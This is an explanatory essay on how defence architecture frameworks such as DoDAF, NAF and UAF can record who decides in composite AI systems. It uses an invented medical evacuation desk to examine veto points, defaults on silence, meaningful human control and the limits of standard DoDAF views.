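# Using defence architecture frameworks to show where people decide in composite AI systems

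## Architecture frameworks and composite AI systems

An architecture framework is a standard set of diagrams and tables for describing a large system. Defence ministries use these frameworks because a modern military system is too complex to show in one diagram. A budget planner, an engineer connecting two radios and an officer on duty need different views of the same system, and those views must be consistent. The US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025) has a framework called DoDAF. Britain, NATO and the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, have produced related frameworks.

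Some systems that these documents must describe now contain several AI models, which pass work to one another and to people. When such a system launches an aircraft or delays a rescue, people will want to know who decided, where a machine's output entered the decision, and whether anyone could have stopped it. The frameworks seem a sensible place to record the answers. According to version 4.1 of NATO's framework (NATO, 2026), one use of an architecture is to study how participants, processes, roles and responsibilities fit together. It is much less clear whether the diagrams can show this for decisions that software partly makes, and judging that requires some vocabulary.

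### The vocabulary of architecture description

In an invented example, a desk at a military headquarters receives radio calls from medics and sends aircraft to collect the wounded. One officer takes the calls and another approves each flight.

The *architecture* of the desk is how it is actually put together. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, which NATO follows, defines architecture as a system's fundamental concepts or properties, embodied in its elements, their relationships and the principles of its design. One part of this desk's architecture is that no aircraft leaves without approval. An *architecture description* is the set of diagrams, tables and definitions that record the architecture. If the night shift starts launching aircraft first and getting approval afterwards, the architecture has changed and the description no longer matches it.

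A *viewpoint* is a set of rules for describing a system for one set of concerns. For the desk, a viewpoint on daily operations might require each activity to be drawn as a box, labelled with the post that does the work, and each handover as an arrow. A *view* is one diagram or table made by following those rules. Here it would be three boxes in a row, "take call", "approve launch" and "fly", with a post named in each. Usage varies. DoD (2015) calls the single diagram or table a "model" and a themed collection of them a "viewpoint", and specifies more than fifty models in eight viewpoints. "View" is the safer word here because "model" could also mean an AI model.

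A *metamodel* is the defined list of things and relations that the views may contain. The desk could use a small one containing persons, activities, messages, and a relation called "performs". An architect could then record that the second officer performs "approve launch", but not that the pilot may overrule the launch, because the list has no relation for overruling. That information would have to go into a free-text note, where queries would not find it. Real metamodels are far larger, and the people who maintain them argue over this sort of distinction. In the 2015 revision of DoDAF, the working group separated guidance, which influences an activity, from rules, which control it. At the desk, advice to prefer the nearest aircraft would be guidance, and the ban on unapproved flights would be a rule.

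The metamodel also keeps the views consistent. If "approve launch" appears in a diagram and again in a table, both must refer to the same activity with the same properties, a condition that DoD calls concordance.

A *traceability matrix* is a table that links the items of one list to those of another. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Architecture Framework (MODAF)*, the British framework, has a whole category of "mapping" views of this kind. For the desk, a matrix of activities against equipment could be as small as this:

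| Activity | Radio | Aircraft tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Take call | X | |
| Approve launch | | X |
| Fly | X | X |

Matrices are dull to read but good at exposing gaps, because an empty row is easier to notice than an arrow missing from a diagram. Their weakness is that a cross can be ambiguous. In a matrix of activities against people, it might mean that the person does the work, hears about it afterwards, or has the power to stop it. Unless the metamodel distinguishes these relations, the table will look complete without showing where people decide, which matters most here.

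### Where the four frameworks came from

The later defence frameworks derive from DoDAF, whose version 1.0 is dated February 2004 (DoD, 2004). The Ministry of Defence built MODAF from that version and released it in August 2005. NATO then used MODAF as the template for version 3 of the NATO Architecture Framework (NAF), issued in 2007. The Object Management Group, which publishes modelling standards for software and systems, wrote a common profile so that one modelling tool could serve both DoDAF and MODAF, and later developed it into the Unified Architecture Framework (UAF). For NAF version 4, NATO switched to commercial metamodels, those of UAF and ArchiMate, a modelling language used mostly in business.

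Three of the four frameworks are still in use. The exception is MODAF, whose archived site lists its last release as May 2010 and now carries a notice of withdrawal. NATO issued NAF 4.1 in March 2026. The Object Management Group's *Unified Architecture Framework (UAF) Domain Metamodel Version 1.3* (2024) is a maintained specification with its own family of views for personnel. DoDAF has the oldest content of the three. DoD finalised version 2.02 in October 2010 and last revised it in January 2015. The DoD CIO's *DOD Architecture Framework Version 2.02* page still presents that version, under the department's new name.

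Although DoDAF is old, an architect can include an AI classifier in a DoDAF diagram without waiting for a new edition. DoDAF uses the term *performer* for whatever carries out an activity, and a performer may be a person, an organisation, a system or a service. The drawback is that a diagram can show the classifier and a human officer as the same kind of box.

A framework's publication is also weak evidence that anyone followed it. NATO says it replaced version 3 of its architecture framework partly because projects did not apply it consistently, and it describes the version 4 methodology as guidance that each organisation should tailor.

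### What US rules still require after the 2025 reform

For years, American programme staff encountered DoDAF through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process for setting military requirements. The Joint Staff used JCIDS to review and validate what the armed services proposed to buy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCIDS Manual* (2018) included a DoDAF primer as an appendix.

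The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) ordered the Joint Staff to begin closing JCIDS down at once and to rescind its manuals within 120 days. The services now validate their own requirements, except where the law demands a joint decision. (The published order is dated 7 November 2025, but the US Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) gives the earlier date of 20 August.) In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025), Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the closure a "major change", though one in line with the recent shift of initiative towards the services.

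The replacement for JCIDS took effect on 15 January 2026. Under JCIDS, reviewers could reject a document for its formatting, according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of slides from the US military's health research symposium (MHSRS). The Joint Staff now accepts whatever format a service uses and has delegated certifications to the services.

However, DoD's interoperability rules also call for DoDAF content, and the reform order does not mention them. Before a military IT system may connect to an operational DoD network, it needs an interoperability certificate, an interim certificate, a waiver or an exemption. The governing instruction, DoD's *Interoperability of Information Technology, Including National Security Systems* (2022), obliges the services and agencies to require DoDAF content in the first architecture viewpoints that a programme submits with its interoperability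 requirements. Later views may use the DoDAF version that the programme started with, and managers need not redraw anything just because DoDAF has changed. The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), which issues the certificates, added minimum DoDAF requirements to its procedures in 2014, according to the change log in its *Interoperability Process Guide* (2023). AI.mil's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, from the Pentagon's AI office, also refers readers to the 2022 instruction.

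The requirement therefore survives in a narrower form, based on the interoperability instruction and no longer on JCIDS. It is also somewhat uncertain, because the instruction relies on the JCIDS Manual to define the "net-ready" content that a programme must supply, and the reform order told the Joint Staff to rescind that manual. The order also told acquisition officials to remove references to JCIDS from their policies, so the instruction's wording may well change. Until it does, much depends on what each service chooses to ask for.

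An American version of the evacuation desk would probably fall under the instruction, which covers IT that directly supports military missions or shares data in joint operations, but not IT used only for training, testing or simulation. But DoD wants these views in order to assess whether information, data and services pass properly between systems. A programme could document every message at the desk to that standard without specifying who may stop a flight.

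### The evacuation desk with AI in it

A *composite AI system* consists of several AI models, other software and people that pass work to one another. A *model output* is what an AI component passes on, such as a label, a score, a plan, some text or a command. Each output becomes the input to the next step, so an early mistake can pass through many steps and look more official at each one.

The full version of the evacuation desk is such a system. It is invented and describes no real unit or product. P stands for a person, M for an AI model and A for an action with consequences outside the system.

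| Label | Who or what | Part in the process |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Medic | Radios in a request for evacuation |
| M1 | Speech-to-text model | Transcribes the call |
| M2 | Language model | Fills in the request form from the transcript |
| P2 | Watch officer | Can correct the form |
| M3 | Classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories | Sets the urgency |
| A2 | Evacuation delayed | Low-urgency cases go into a queue, with no question put to anyone |
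| M4 | Planner | For all other cases, proposes an aircraft and a route |
| P3 | Launch authority | Approves the proposal |
| M5 | Agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software | Sends the order |
| P4 | Aircraft commander | Can refuse before take-off |
| A1 | Aircraft takes off | Ends the launch branch |

The process forks at M3. One branch ends in A1 and the other in A2, and both are *consequential actions*, meaning steps that affect people or property outside the system. The delay is less visible than the take-off but may matter more to the casualty.

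People tend to reassure others about a system like this by saying that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person takes part somewhere in the automated process. At this desk, four people do. Suppose the medic reports that a casualty is "not breathing well" and M1 drops the "not". M2 enters normal breathing on the form. P2 looks over the form, which is complete and plausible, and leaves it unchanged. M3 rates the case as low urgency, and the casualty waits, although none of the four people chose the delay. P3 and P4 never hear of the case because they are both on the other branch.

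P2 controls the wording of the form but not the urgency rating, which M3 assigns after P2 has read the form. A corrected form might have led M3 to a different rating, which is why the watch officer's step is worth having. But if the form is accurate and M3 misjudges the case, P2 has nothing to correct.

The launch branch has more human control, but "in the loop" describes it no better. P3 decides only on the one aircraft and route that M4 proposes, rather than choosing from everything available. P4 can keep the aircraft on the ground but cannot send a different one. "In the loop" could refer to either of these powers or to P2's power over the form, so a reader cannot tell which is meant.

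### Decision authority, veto points and accountability

*Decision authority* is a named role's recognised right to make a given decision. P3 has this authority for launches, but nobody at the desk has it for delays. Somebody must have decided how M3 separates low-urgency cases from the rest, and in effect that person decided thousands of cases in advance, but the process diagram does not show them.

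A *veto point* is a place in the process where a person can stop or change what happens next. P4's refusal and P2's chance to correct the form are both veto points, but neither carries the authority to order a launch. A veto point also needs a *default on silence*, which is what the system does if the person there does not respond in time. Suppose P3 has stepped away when M4's proposal arrives. The system could let the proposal lapse, which would keep the aircraft on the ground, or let it go through after two minutes, which would launch the aircraft. The same box in a diagram could represent either default.

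A drawing cannot show all of this. NATO distinguishes static analyses, which analysts do largely on paper with queries and comparisons, from dynamic ones, which simulate how a system performs over time. A matrix can record that P4 may refuse, but a dynamic analysis is needed to judge whether P4 has enough time between M5's order and take-off to find a reason for refusing.

*Accountability* is the duty of a person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. The accountable party need not have made the decision or been able to stop it. DoD applies this principle to architecture work itself. A manager may delegate drawing up an architecture to a qualified architect, but the manager's responsibility does not change. Similarly, the commander of the headquarters might have to answer for a delayed evacuation without ever having seen the form, the rating or the queue. The accountable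 party could instead be the office that bought M3 or the medical staff who agreed to the urgency categories. The process as described does not establish which of them is accountable, and an architect who filled in a name would be making a policy decision.

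## Settling who may decide before drawing anything

An architect who draws the evacuation desk as it stands will produce a diagram of a system in which nobody decides on delays. In "Who Gets to Decide?", a 2026 opinion article in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Jimmie McEver of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory writes that engineers instinctively turn to familiar tools such as architecture frameworks, requirements and verification procedures. McEver accepts that engineers will need these tools, but argues that they "address the wrong level of the problem" if nobody has first designed how the organisation makes decisions.

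McEver has a similar complaint about much of AI governance. A model card, a short account of a model and its test results, describes what the model can do but does not settle who may act on its outputs or what happens when conditions change. Hospitals already separate ability from authority for people. Even when a surgeon is fully qualified, the hospital decides which operations that surgeon may do alone and which need a second opinion. At the evacuation desk, even if M3 had excellent test results, the headquarters would still have to decide who may leave a casualty waiting.

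### The three dimensions of command and control

McEver starts from military theory. In *Understanding Command and Control*, Alberts and Hayes (2006) describe any approach to command along three dimensions: the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction among the people involved, and the distribution of information.

*Decision rights* are nearly the same as decision authority. They belong to whoever others accept as the authoritative source on a choice in given circumstances, and that acceptance may rest on law, regulation, role, practice, merit or force of personality. Alberts and Hayes count choices to do nothing and choices people make without noticing as decisions. By that definition, the delay in A2 is a decision even if nobody thought of it as one.

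*Patterns of interaction* cover who can reach whom, through what medium, and whether the parties can discuss what a message means or only receive it. Alberts and Hayes point out that one missing key word in voice traffic can change what listeners believe and then do. They had human listeners in mind, but M1's lost "not" is the same kind of error, and nothing at the desk lets the medic hear the form read back.

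The *distribution of information* is who knows what. At the desk, neither P3 nor P4 knows about the queue of delayed cases.

Alberts and Hayes treat decision rights as the most fundamental of the three, because the allocation of rights affects who deals with whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. Events can also change who holds those rights. A junior commander who is caught in an ambush, abandons the plan, acts, and tells headquarters afterwards has taken a right that the plan gave to someone else. Alberts and Hayes want to know how an organisation really operates, which may differ from its formal rules because of tradition, culture or training. An architect who works only from the organisation chart will miss that difference.

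### The maintenance fleet

McEver applies the three dimensions to an organisation that uses AI to rank inspections and repairs across a scattered fleet. A conventional review would check whether the model is accurate, fair, documented and tested. McEver thinks those checks are necessary and adds a design choice for each dimension.

The first concerns decision rights. The model recommends an order of repairs, which a fleet manager may override when it conflicts with operational commitments. The system logs every override because a cluster of them may show where the model's assumptions no longer hold. In McEver's plan for the pattern of interaction, the manager normally monitors the model but must actively approve its recommendations when its confidence falls below a threshold. The information given to technicians includes the main factors behind each recommendation, so that they can report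 problems the model has no data on, such as a part that has been running hot.

The switch from monitoring to active approval changes the manager's workload and also what happens when the manager does not respond. While the manager monitors, repairs presumably go ahead unless the manager objects, but under active approval they wait. Because the person and perhaps even the screen are the same, a manager could miss the change and leave repairs stalled while believing that they were under way. McEver therefore wants the organisation to design the switch explicitly and rehearse it, and compares one that has not done so with a military unit whose rehearsals leave out the hard parts.

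This is a thought experiment, with no data on whether such a switch works. The trigger looks like its weak part. McEver acknowledges that AI systems can be confidently wrong. At the desk, M3 would probably rate the misheard case with high confidence, so a confidence threshold would not bring in a person. The desk would need an additional trigger, such as a mismatch between two independent transcriptions of the call.

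*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) goes further than McEver and proposes that an organisation continuously adjust an AI's authority using Bayesian learning, which updates an estimate as each new result arrives. That might make better use of the evidence, but P3 has to know at three in the morning whether the system is waiting for approval. A boundary that may move after every case would be harder to document and rehearse than a few named switches.

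### Whether drawing can come first

An architect could fairly reply to McEver that people often discover nobody owns a decision by trying to draw it. Someone filling in a table of actions against roles reaches A2 and finds no name to enter. Until then, each officer at the desk could have assumed that another was handling delays. If the headquarters had to finish designing its decisions before anyone drew anything, it would lose an easy way of finding out what needed designing.

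A diagram can reveal that decision rights are missing only if it has a place to record them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that in scientific systems made of several AI agents, labels such as "planner" or "critic" describe an expected function and may leave decision rights unspecified. A critic may notice a problem but have no authority to stop the work. A diagram of these agents would look complete even if it didn't show who has that authority.

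The accuracy of a view also depends on where the architect gets the names. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes an invented company that deploys an AI agent to pre-approve discounts and configures it from the role permissions in its software. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director who lacks the permission, but it cannot recognise the person the company relies on for these decisions, because that person has no formal authority in the system. An architect who drew a view from the same permissions would also omit that person.

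Rough drawings are therefore a good way to find unassigned decisions, and there is little reason to forbid them. But McEver is right about the next step. An architect who finds the gap at A2 has no authority to fill it, and a polished set of views built around the gap would make it harder to notice.

### Naming a person's position

When the headquarters assigns its decisions, it needs terms for what each person may do. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) reviews two well-known schemes. One is Thomas Sheridan's ten levels of automation, which rank the relationship between person and machine. At level 7 the machine acts on its own but must report to the user, and at level 10 it has full authority to act without prior approval. Miller objects that these levels describe the authority relationship but little of what either party is doing.

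Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly fixed this by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A single level for the whole evacuation desk would hide the difference between its launch and delay branches. On the launch branch, software does most of the analysis, P3 chooses the action, and software then sends the order. On the delay branch, software does everything once P2 has finished with the form.

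Miller considers four functions too coarse and prefers to rate individual tasks, together with the resources that a subordinate may commit. Miller's own scale of authority descends through seven levels: full, inform, override, approval, recommend, monitor and none. The difference between override and approval matters most for veto points, because a subordinate waits under approval but proceeds under override unless the supervisor steps in.

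Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) show that the American Patriot air-defence missile system can operate on either side of that border. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, an arrangement they call "in the loop". In automatic mode, which they call "on the loop", it fires unless an operator overrides it. They complain that people use "in the loop" for systems as different as missile defences, self-driving cars and email filters.

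McEver lists several positions between full manual control and full autonomy, including approving, monitoring, overriding, setting intent and handling exceptions. McEver does not define them, but they could apply to the desk as follows.

| Position | If the person does nothing | At the evacuation desk |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The step waits | P3, for launches |
| Override | The step goes ahead | P2, if an unchecked form still goes to M3 |
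| Monitor | The step goes ahead | Nobody watches the queue |
| Set intent | The system keeps to the limits last given | Whoever fixed M3's urgency categories |
| Handle exceptions | Ordinary cases go ahead; the designer must choose what happens to the rest | Nobody |

Even these plain words need definitions. In McEver's sense, a person who monitors watches the AI, but in Miller's scale "monitor" means that the subordinate, usually the machine, watches the supervisor work and offers criticism, so two teams could write "monitor" beside the same box and mean opposite arrangements.

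*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, reports that recent research increasingly treats decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. That is probably more accurate than a choice between "human" and "autonomous". But at some point on the continuum, the default when nobody responds changes from holding the aircraft to launching it, and P3 depends on which side of that point the desk is on.

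### Tracking and tracing

A person can occupy any of these positions and have little real control. Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons adopted the phrase *meaningful human control* for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain why being in the loop is not enough for such control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not another part that matters more morally. Or they may lack the information or options to do more than press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, both necessary.

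Under *tracking*, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. At the desk, one such reason is that a casualty who is struggling to breathe should fly first, and the relevant fact is how well this casualty is breathing. The transcription dropped the word "not", so the system didn't receive that fact. A single transcription error is weak evidence that the system fails the condition, because tracking concerns what the system is able to do. Frequent errors of this kind, with nobody placed to catch them, would be much stronger evidence.

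*Tracing* requires that people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation, who need not be the person at the desk. The delay in A2 might lead back to the medical staff who agreed to the urgency categories, though they never heard of this casualty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn against stopping once a name has been found. Criminal responsibility, for instance, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and blaming someone who lacked them may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The medical staff would at least need to have known that the system would queue cases without referring them to anyone.

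Architecture documents can help with tracing, since they can record names and the links between them. Tracking depends on how the system behaves, so the headquarters would have to test for it.

A NATO research group known as HFM-330 tried to turn meaningful human control into something that engineers could specify. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on four years of its work. In the group's working description, people have control if they can make "informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", whether to produce a wanted effect or prevent an unwanted one. The group built on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team, all of them matters of degree:

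- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- ability to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do

The group used these to draft sample requirements. One is that the system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand what is happening, decide and act. Those two words are in brackets because each project must replace them with its own measurable figure and a test for it. This is more useful to an engineer than a slogan, but setting the figure and the test is the hardest part of the work and is still to be done.

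All this should prevent what Boardman and McNeish call *nominal* control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, and that person may take the blame without having had the power to affect the result. Boardman and McNeish also accept that real-time supervision is sometimes impossible, because an enemy has cut communications or the system must react too fast. People must then exercise control in advance by limiting where, when and how the system may act, and must also foresee the moral and legal difficulties.

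People may control each AI system separately but lose control when several systems and teams interact. Boardman and McNeish leave this problem to future work, but it is the most worrying one for composite AI systems. P2, P3 and P4 could each do well on all six dimensions without any of them knowing about the casualty in the queue.

### A record for every human decision

The headquarters can put its answers into a *decision record*, a short form it completes for every human decision before it commissions the finished views. Here is the record for P3, assuming the commander has settled what the process left open, such as the time limit.

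| Field | Entry for P3 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to launch the proposed flight |
| Role | Launch authority |
| Source of authority | Written order from the headquarters commander |
| Model outputs seen | M4's proposal: one aircraft, one route |
| Other information | Weather and threat reports |
| Time available | Two minutes from the arrival of the proposal |
| Options | Approve or reject |
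| Default on silence | The proposal lapses and the aircraft stays on the ground |
| Who is accountable | Headquarters commander, under the same order |

Several of the entries need justification. The source of authority is a written order, and if the night shift actually launches first and asks later, the commander has to change either the order or the practice. The model outputs include neither the transcript nor the form, so P3 cannot catch an error that M4 has inherited from them. The default when nobody responds puts the aircrew's safety ahead of the casualty's, and the headquarters still has to decide who takes over a lapsed case. Simulation is needed to establish whether two minutes is enough.

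The options field shows how narrow P3's authority is. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. P3 sees only one option. M4 may have discarded a faster aircraft for a reason that P3 would reject, and P3 has no way of knowing. Showing P3 the second-best plan as well would probably give P3 more control than an extra minute to decide.

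The record for A2 is much emptier.

| Field | Entry for A2 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a low-urgency casualty should wait |
| Role | |
| Source of authority | None found |
| Model outputs seen | None; M3's rating sends the case straight to the queue |
| Other information | None |
| Time available | None; the case enters the queue at once |
| Options | None offered to anyone |
| Default on silence | The casualty waits |
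| Who is accountable | Not settled |

The system never prompts anyone for a decision, so the default on silence applies every time. The architect should leave the role blank and take the form to the commander. P2 is the nearest person but has finished with the form before M3 rates the case, so entering "watch officer" would give P2 nominal control and possibly the blame.

The commander could fill the blank by requiring someone to approve each delay. That person would need time, information and a real alternative to the queue, and on a busy night might start approving delays without considering them. Or the commander could rely on control in advance and name a senior medical officer to decide where low urgency begins and how long a case may wait before the system must alert a person. The record would then describe a different decision, which the officer might make twice a year, with M3's test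 results and weeks to think. If the officer did nothing, the old boundary would stay in force. Casualties would still enter the queue without anyone looking at their cases, but the system would alert someone to the one who was "not breathing well" when the time limit ran out.

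## What the standard DoDAF views show about people

Suppose the headquarters has completed a decision record for every human decision except the missing one about delays, and now asks its architect for the standard DoDAF views. Two of DoDAF's eight viewpoints contain most of what it can show about decisions. The operational viewpoint (OV) covers who needs to do what, and the systems viewpoint (SV) covers the equipment and software. Each view has a code, such as OV-2 or SV-4.

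There are two official descriptions of these views, the web pages on version 2.02 and the Department of Defense's *DoD Architecture Framework Version 2.02, Change 1, Volume II* (2015), which redefines many of the views. They agree on most points but differ on whether software may appear in the operational views, which makes a large difference at this desk.

### What counts as a performer

A DoDAF performer may be a person or a machine. According to the Department of Defense web page *Performers*, it may also be a combination of the two, and a system may include people. P3, M3 and the whole desk are therefore all performers. The metamodel has separate categories for people in roles and for systems, so if the architect enters the distinction, the data will keep it even where a diagram does not show it.

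The link between a performer and an activity is also imprecise. The glossary in the Department of Defense's 2015 volume defines it as an overlap in which the performer may do the activity alone or with others. At the desk, M2 fills in the request form and P2 may correct it. If the architect links both of them to "complete form", the links are accurate but do not distinguish filling in the form from having the power to correct it.

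The 2015 volume also defines a narrower class, the "performer capable of responsibility", which is answerable or accountable for the action it performs. Organisations and persons in roles belong to this class, but systems and services do not. Only such performers may appear in OV-2, OV-4, OV-5b and OV-6c. This restriction can mislead a reader who wants to find the people in a diagram. OV-5b must include performers, and M3, as a classifier, is not eligible to be one. The architect would probably enter the desk or the headquarters as the performer of "set urgency", and the diagram would then show a responsible body setting the urgency of each case when nobody in that body does so.

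*Cameo and DoDAF Training* (Popeck, 2023), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, defines an operational performer more broadly, as a system, a module, a human or a physical device. Under that definition, M3 can have its own box in the diagram. This suits the desk better, because the label "urgency classifier" would at least describe M3 accurately.

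### The operational views

OV-2 shows who needs to exchange what. Its arrows, called needlines, represent a need to pass something on, by whatever means. P3's approval would appear as an arrow from the launch authority to the aircraft commander. The Department of Defense's *OV-2* tells architects to leave out any point that only routes information, so if A produces a report, B forwards it and C uses it, the needline runs straight from A to C. An architect who thinks of M1 and M2 as a way of getting the medic's call onto a form would draw one arrow from the medic to the watch officer. The diagram would then not show where the "not" was lost. The routing rule does not cover M1 and M2, because they change what they carry, but an architect could easily make this mistake about a transcription tool that usually gets the words right.

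OV-4 is the organisation chart. It can show typical posts or a real organisation at a given date, but the Department of Defense's *OV-4* rules out individual people. For the desk that is mostly an advantage, because a different officer may be on duty each night and the authority to launch belongs to the post. The lines between posts are more of a problem, because DoDAF prescribes no types of interaction beyond the main relation, that one unit is part of another. For anything else, including command, the architect must choose a type from the metamodel or add one. According to the page, the metamodel will define the common types "in time", but the 2015 metamodel diagram for OV-4 has no relation for command. A plain line from the headquarters commander to P3 could mean that the commander may overrule a launch, hears about it the next morning, or approves P3's leave. The 2015 volume also excludes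 activities from OV-4, so the chart cannot connect any post to a particular decision.

That connection belongs in OV-5b, which shows activities and what flows between them. Architects often divide it into *swim lanes*, parallel strips that each hold one performer's activities. P3's lane would contain "approve launch", with the proposal going in and the approval coming out. OV-5b comes closer than any other standard operational view to showing who decides.

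However, the Department of Defense's *OV-5a*, which also covers OV-5b, describes an operational activity as the work required, "specified independently of how it is carried out". The box for "set urgency" is therefore the same whether a nurse or M3 reads the form and rates the case. This is useful early in a procurement, when a ministry wants to describe what it needs without committing to a solution. A description of requirements alone may leave out performers until a later stage of design.

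Choosing between a nurse and a classifier determines both how the work gets done and who decides which casualties wait. The Department of Defense treats the division of work between people and machines as a trade-off and gives performance and cost against benefit as examples of what to analyse, but it doesn't mention authority. If the headquarters hasn't already settled who has the authority to decide, somebody may settle it while comparing costs.

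The symbols in OV-5b can also mislead. In Popeck's slides, a "decision" is a point where one flow divides into several, with conditions on the outgoing arrows. The architect would put this symbol just after "set urgency", where low-urgency cases go to the queue and the others go on to the planner, even though no person makes a decision at that point.

Three further views add behaviour over time. OV-6a lists rules, and the Department of Defense's 2015 volume requires rules for every activity in OV-5b. OV-6a is the natural place for the rules that no aircraft leaves without P3's approval and that a proposal lapses after two minutes without a reply. Because the volume excludes systems and services from OV-6a, the rules for setting urgency would appear there without any sign that software applies them.

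OV-6b follows one thing through its possible states. The flight proposal could go from "waiting" to "approved", "rejected" or "lapsed". DoDAF accepts an expired timer as the trigger for a change, so the view can clearly show what happens by default when nobody responds. But a diagram about the proposal need not name who moves it from one state to another, so it may show "approved" without P3.

OV-6c sets out the events of one scenario in order. It can show the proposal reaching P3, the two minutes P3 has to answer, and P4's chance to refuse. What it shows depends heavily on which scenarios the architect picks, and DoDAF does not specify them. A trace of an ordinary launch would include both officers but not the queue. The misheard call would need its own trace. Under the 2015 restriction on performers, that trace would show the medic calling and the watch officer reading the form, but would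 leave out M1, which lost the word, and M3, which gave the low rating.

### The systems views

SV-4 describes what the systems do and the data they pass between their functions. At the desk, these functions are transcribing the call, filling in the form, rating urgency, proposing a flight and sending the order. The view need not show P3. However, the architect may include people as parts of a system, and the Department of Defense allows a system function to belong to personnel who are integral to the system. If the architect counts P3 as part of an "evacuation planning system", then "approve launch" becomes one of that system's functions. A reader would then reasonably conclude that software approves the launches.

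System boundaries also affect which data exchanges the views show. The DoD CIO explains that SV-6, a related table of data exchanges, is meant to show flows across system boundaries and may not show flows inside a single system. If one supplier delivered M1, M2 and M3 as a single triage product, the transcript with the missing word would pass from M1 to M2 inside that system, and the table could leave it out.

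The three SV-10 views describe systems in the same way that the OV-6 views describe operations. SV-10a holds the rules that systems follow, such as "send low-urgency cases to the queue". This rule is the closest the standard views come to showing the decision behind A2. But the 2015 volume excludes organisations from SV-10a and makes persons in roles optional, so the medical staff who agreed the urgency categories cannot appear there as a body.

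SV-10b shows how a system changes state in response to events. M5 could have a state called "awaiting approval", with one arrow out of it for P3's approval and another for a timeout. Even if the diagram did not name P3, it would still show that M5 cannot send an order on its own.

SV-10c traces a sequence of events and may include both systems and persons in roles. It can show M4 sending a proposal to P3, P3 approving it, M5 sending the order and P4 accepting or refusing. It is probably the best standard view of a human decision at the desk, because it shows the person, the model output and the sequence of events together. But the persons are again optional, so an architect interested only in software could draw M4's proposal followed directly by M5's order, and the view would still conform.

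### Approval as an empty row

SV-5a is the traceability matrix that links the operational views to the systems views. Its rows are operational activities, its columns are system functions, and a cross means the function supports the activity. Here is one for the desk, leaving out the medic's call and the flight.

| Operational activity | Transcribe call | Fill in form | Rate urgency | Propose flight | Send order |
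|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record request | X | X | | | |
| Check form | | | | | |
| Set urgency | | | X | | |
| Plan flight | | | | X | |
| **Approve launch** | | | | | |
| Order launch | | | | | X |
| Accept flight | | | | | |

The row for P3's approval, in bold, is empty, as are the rows for P2 and P4. The row for "Set urgency", in which no person takes part, has a cross and looks complete.

The architect could add a column of performers, but the Department of Defense's *SV-5a* makes that optional. The page does not define a blank cell in the version that uses plain crosses. In the version that uses coloured circles to show the status of each function, a blank means either that nobody has planned any system support for the activity or that the activity and the function are unrelated. Neither meaning covers a person's authority to decide, so a reader of the "approve launch" row cannot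 tell whether the headquarters has deliberately reserved the approval for a human or has not yet found the money to automate it.

The difference matters because the page lists finding gaps as a use of SV-5a. A reviewer looking for gaps in the table will stop at "approve launch" and may recommend a system to fill it, but will pass over "set urgency", where a person is actually missing.

Under a strict reading of the Department of Defense's 2015 volume, the table would show even less. The volume requires every activity in SV-5a to overlap with some system function, and it accepts that some activities in OV-5b have no part that a system performs. "Check form", "approve launch" and "accept flight" would therefore not appear. The table would have four rows, all of them filled, so an evacuation desk with three officers would look fully automatic.

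Suppose P3 reads the proposal on a screen. The architect adds a function called "display proposal" and puts a cross where it meets "approve launch". This is more accurate than a blank, but a cross means only that the system performs a function overlapping the activity. The new cross looks exactly like the one for "set urgency", even though the software does all of "set urgency" and only shows a person some text for "approve launch".

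SV-5b helps even less. The Department of Defense's *Systems Viewpoint* describes it as a mapping of systems to capabilities or operational activities. If the architect uses activities, the columns would be M1 to M5 and P3's row would still be empty. The 2015 volume focuses the view on capabilities, or abilities to achieve a desired effect, and relates systems to them through the activities the systems support. If the architect gives each capability one row, the desk's matrix would have a row such as "evacuate casualties" with a cross under every model, and it would not show any individual decision.

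### The case for DoDAF

A defender of DoDAF could object that this judges each view alone, when architects are expected to use them together. The Department of Defense says that OV-5b, used with OV-2, can clearly show lines of responsibility for activities. If the architect puts every human activity in a lane named after a post, and checks in OV-2 that the right information reaches that post, the two views will show that the launch authority approves launches and the aircraft commander may refuse them. The blank row in SV-5a would then do little harm, because a careful reader would look up "approve launch" in OV-5b and find P3.

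DoDAF also covers decision-makers more fully than its operational and systems views suggest. One of its data views, DIV-2, sets out what they need to know to make particular decisions. The Department of Defense's 2015 volume adds that this view should show how the right data reaches the right person at the right time. An architect preparing DIV-2 for P3 might well notice that the transcript and the form are both missing from it.

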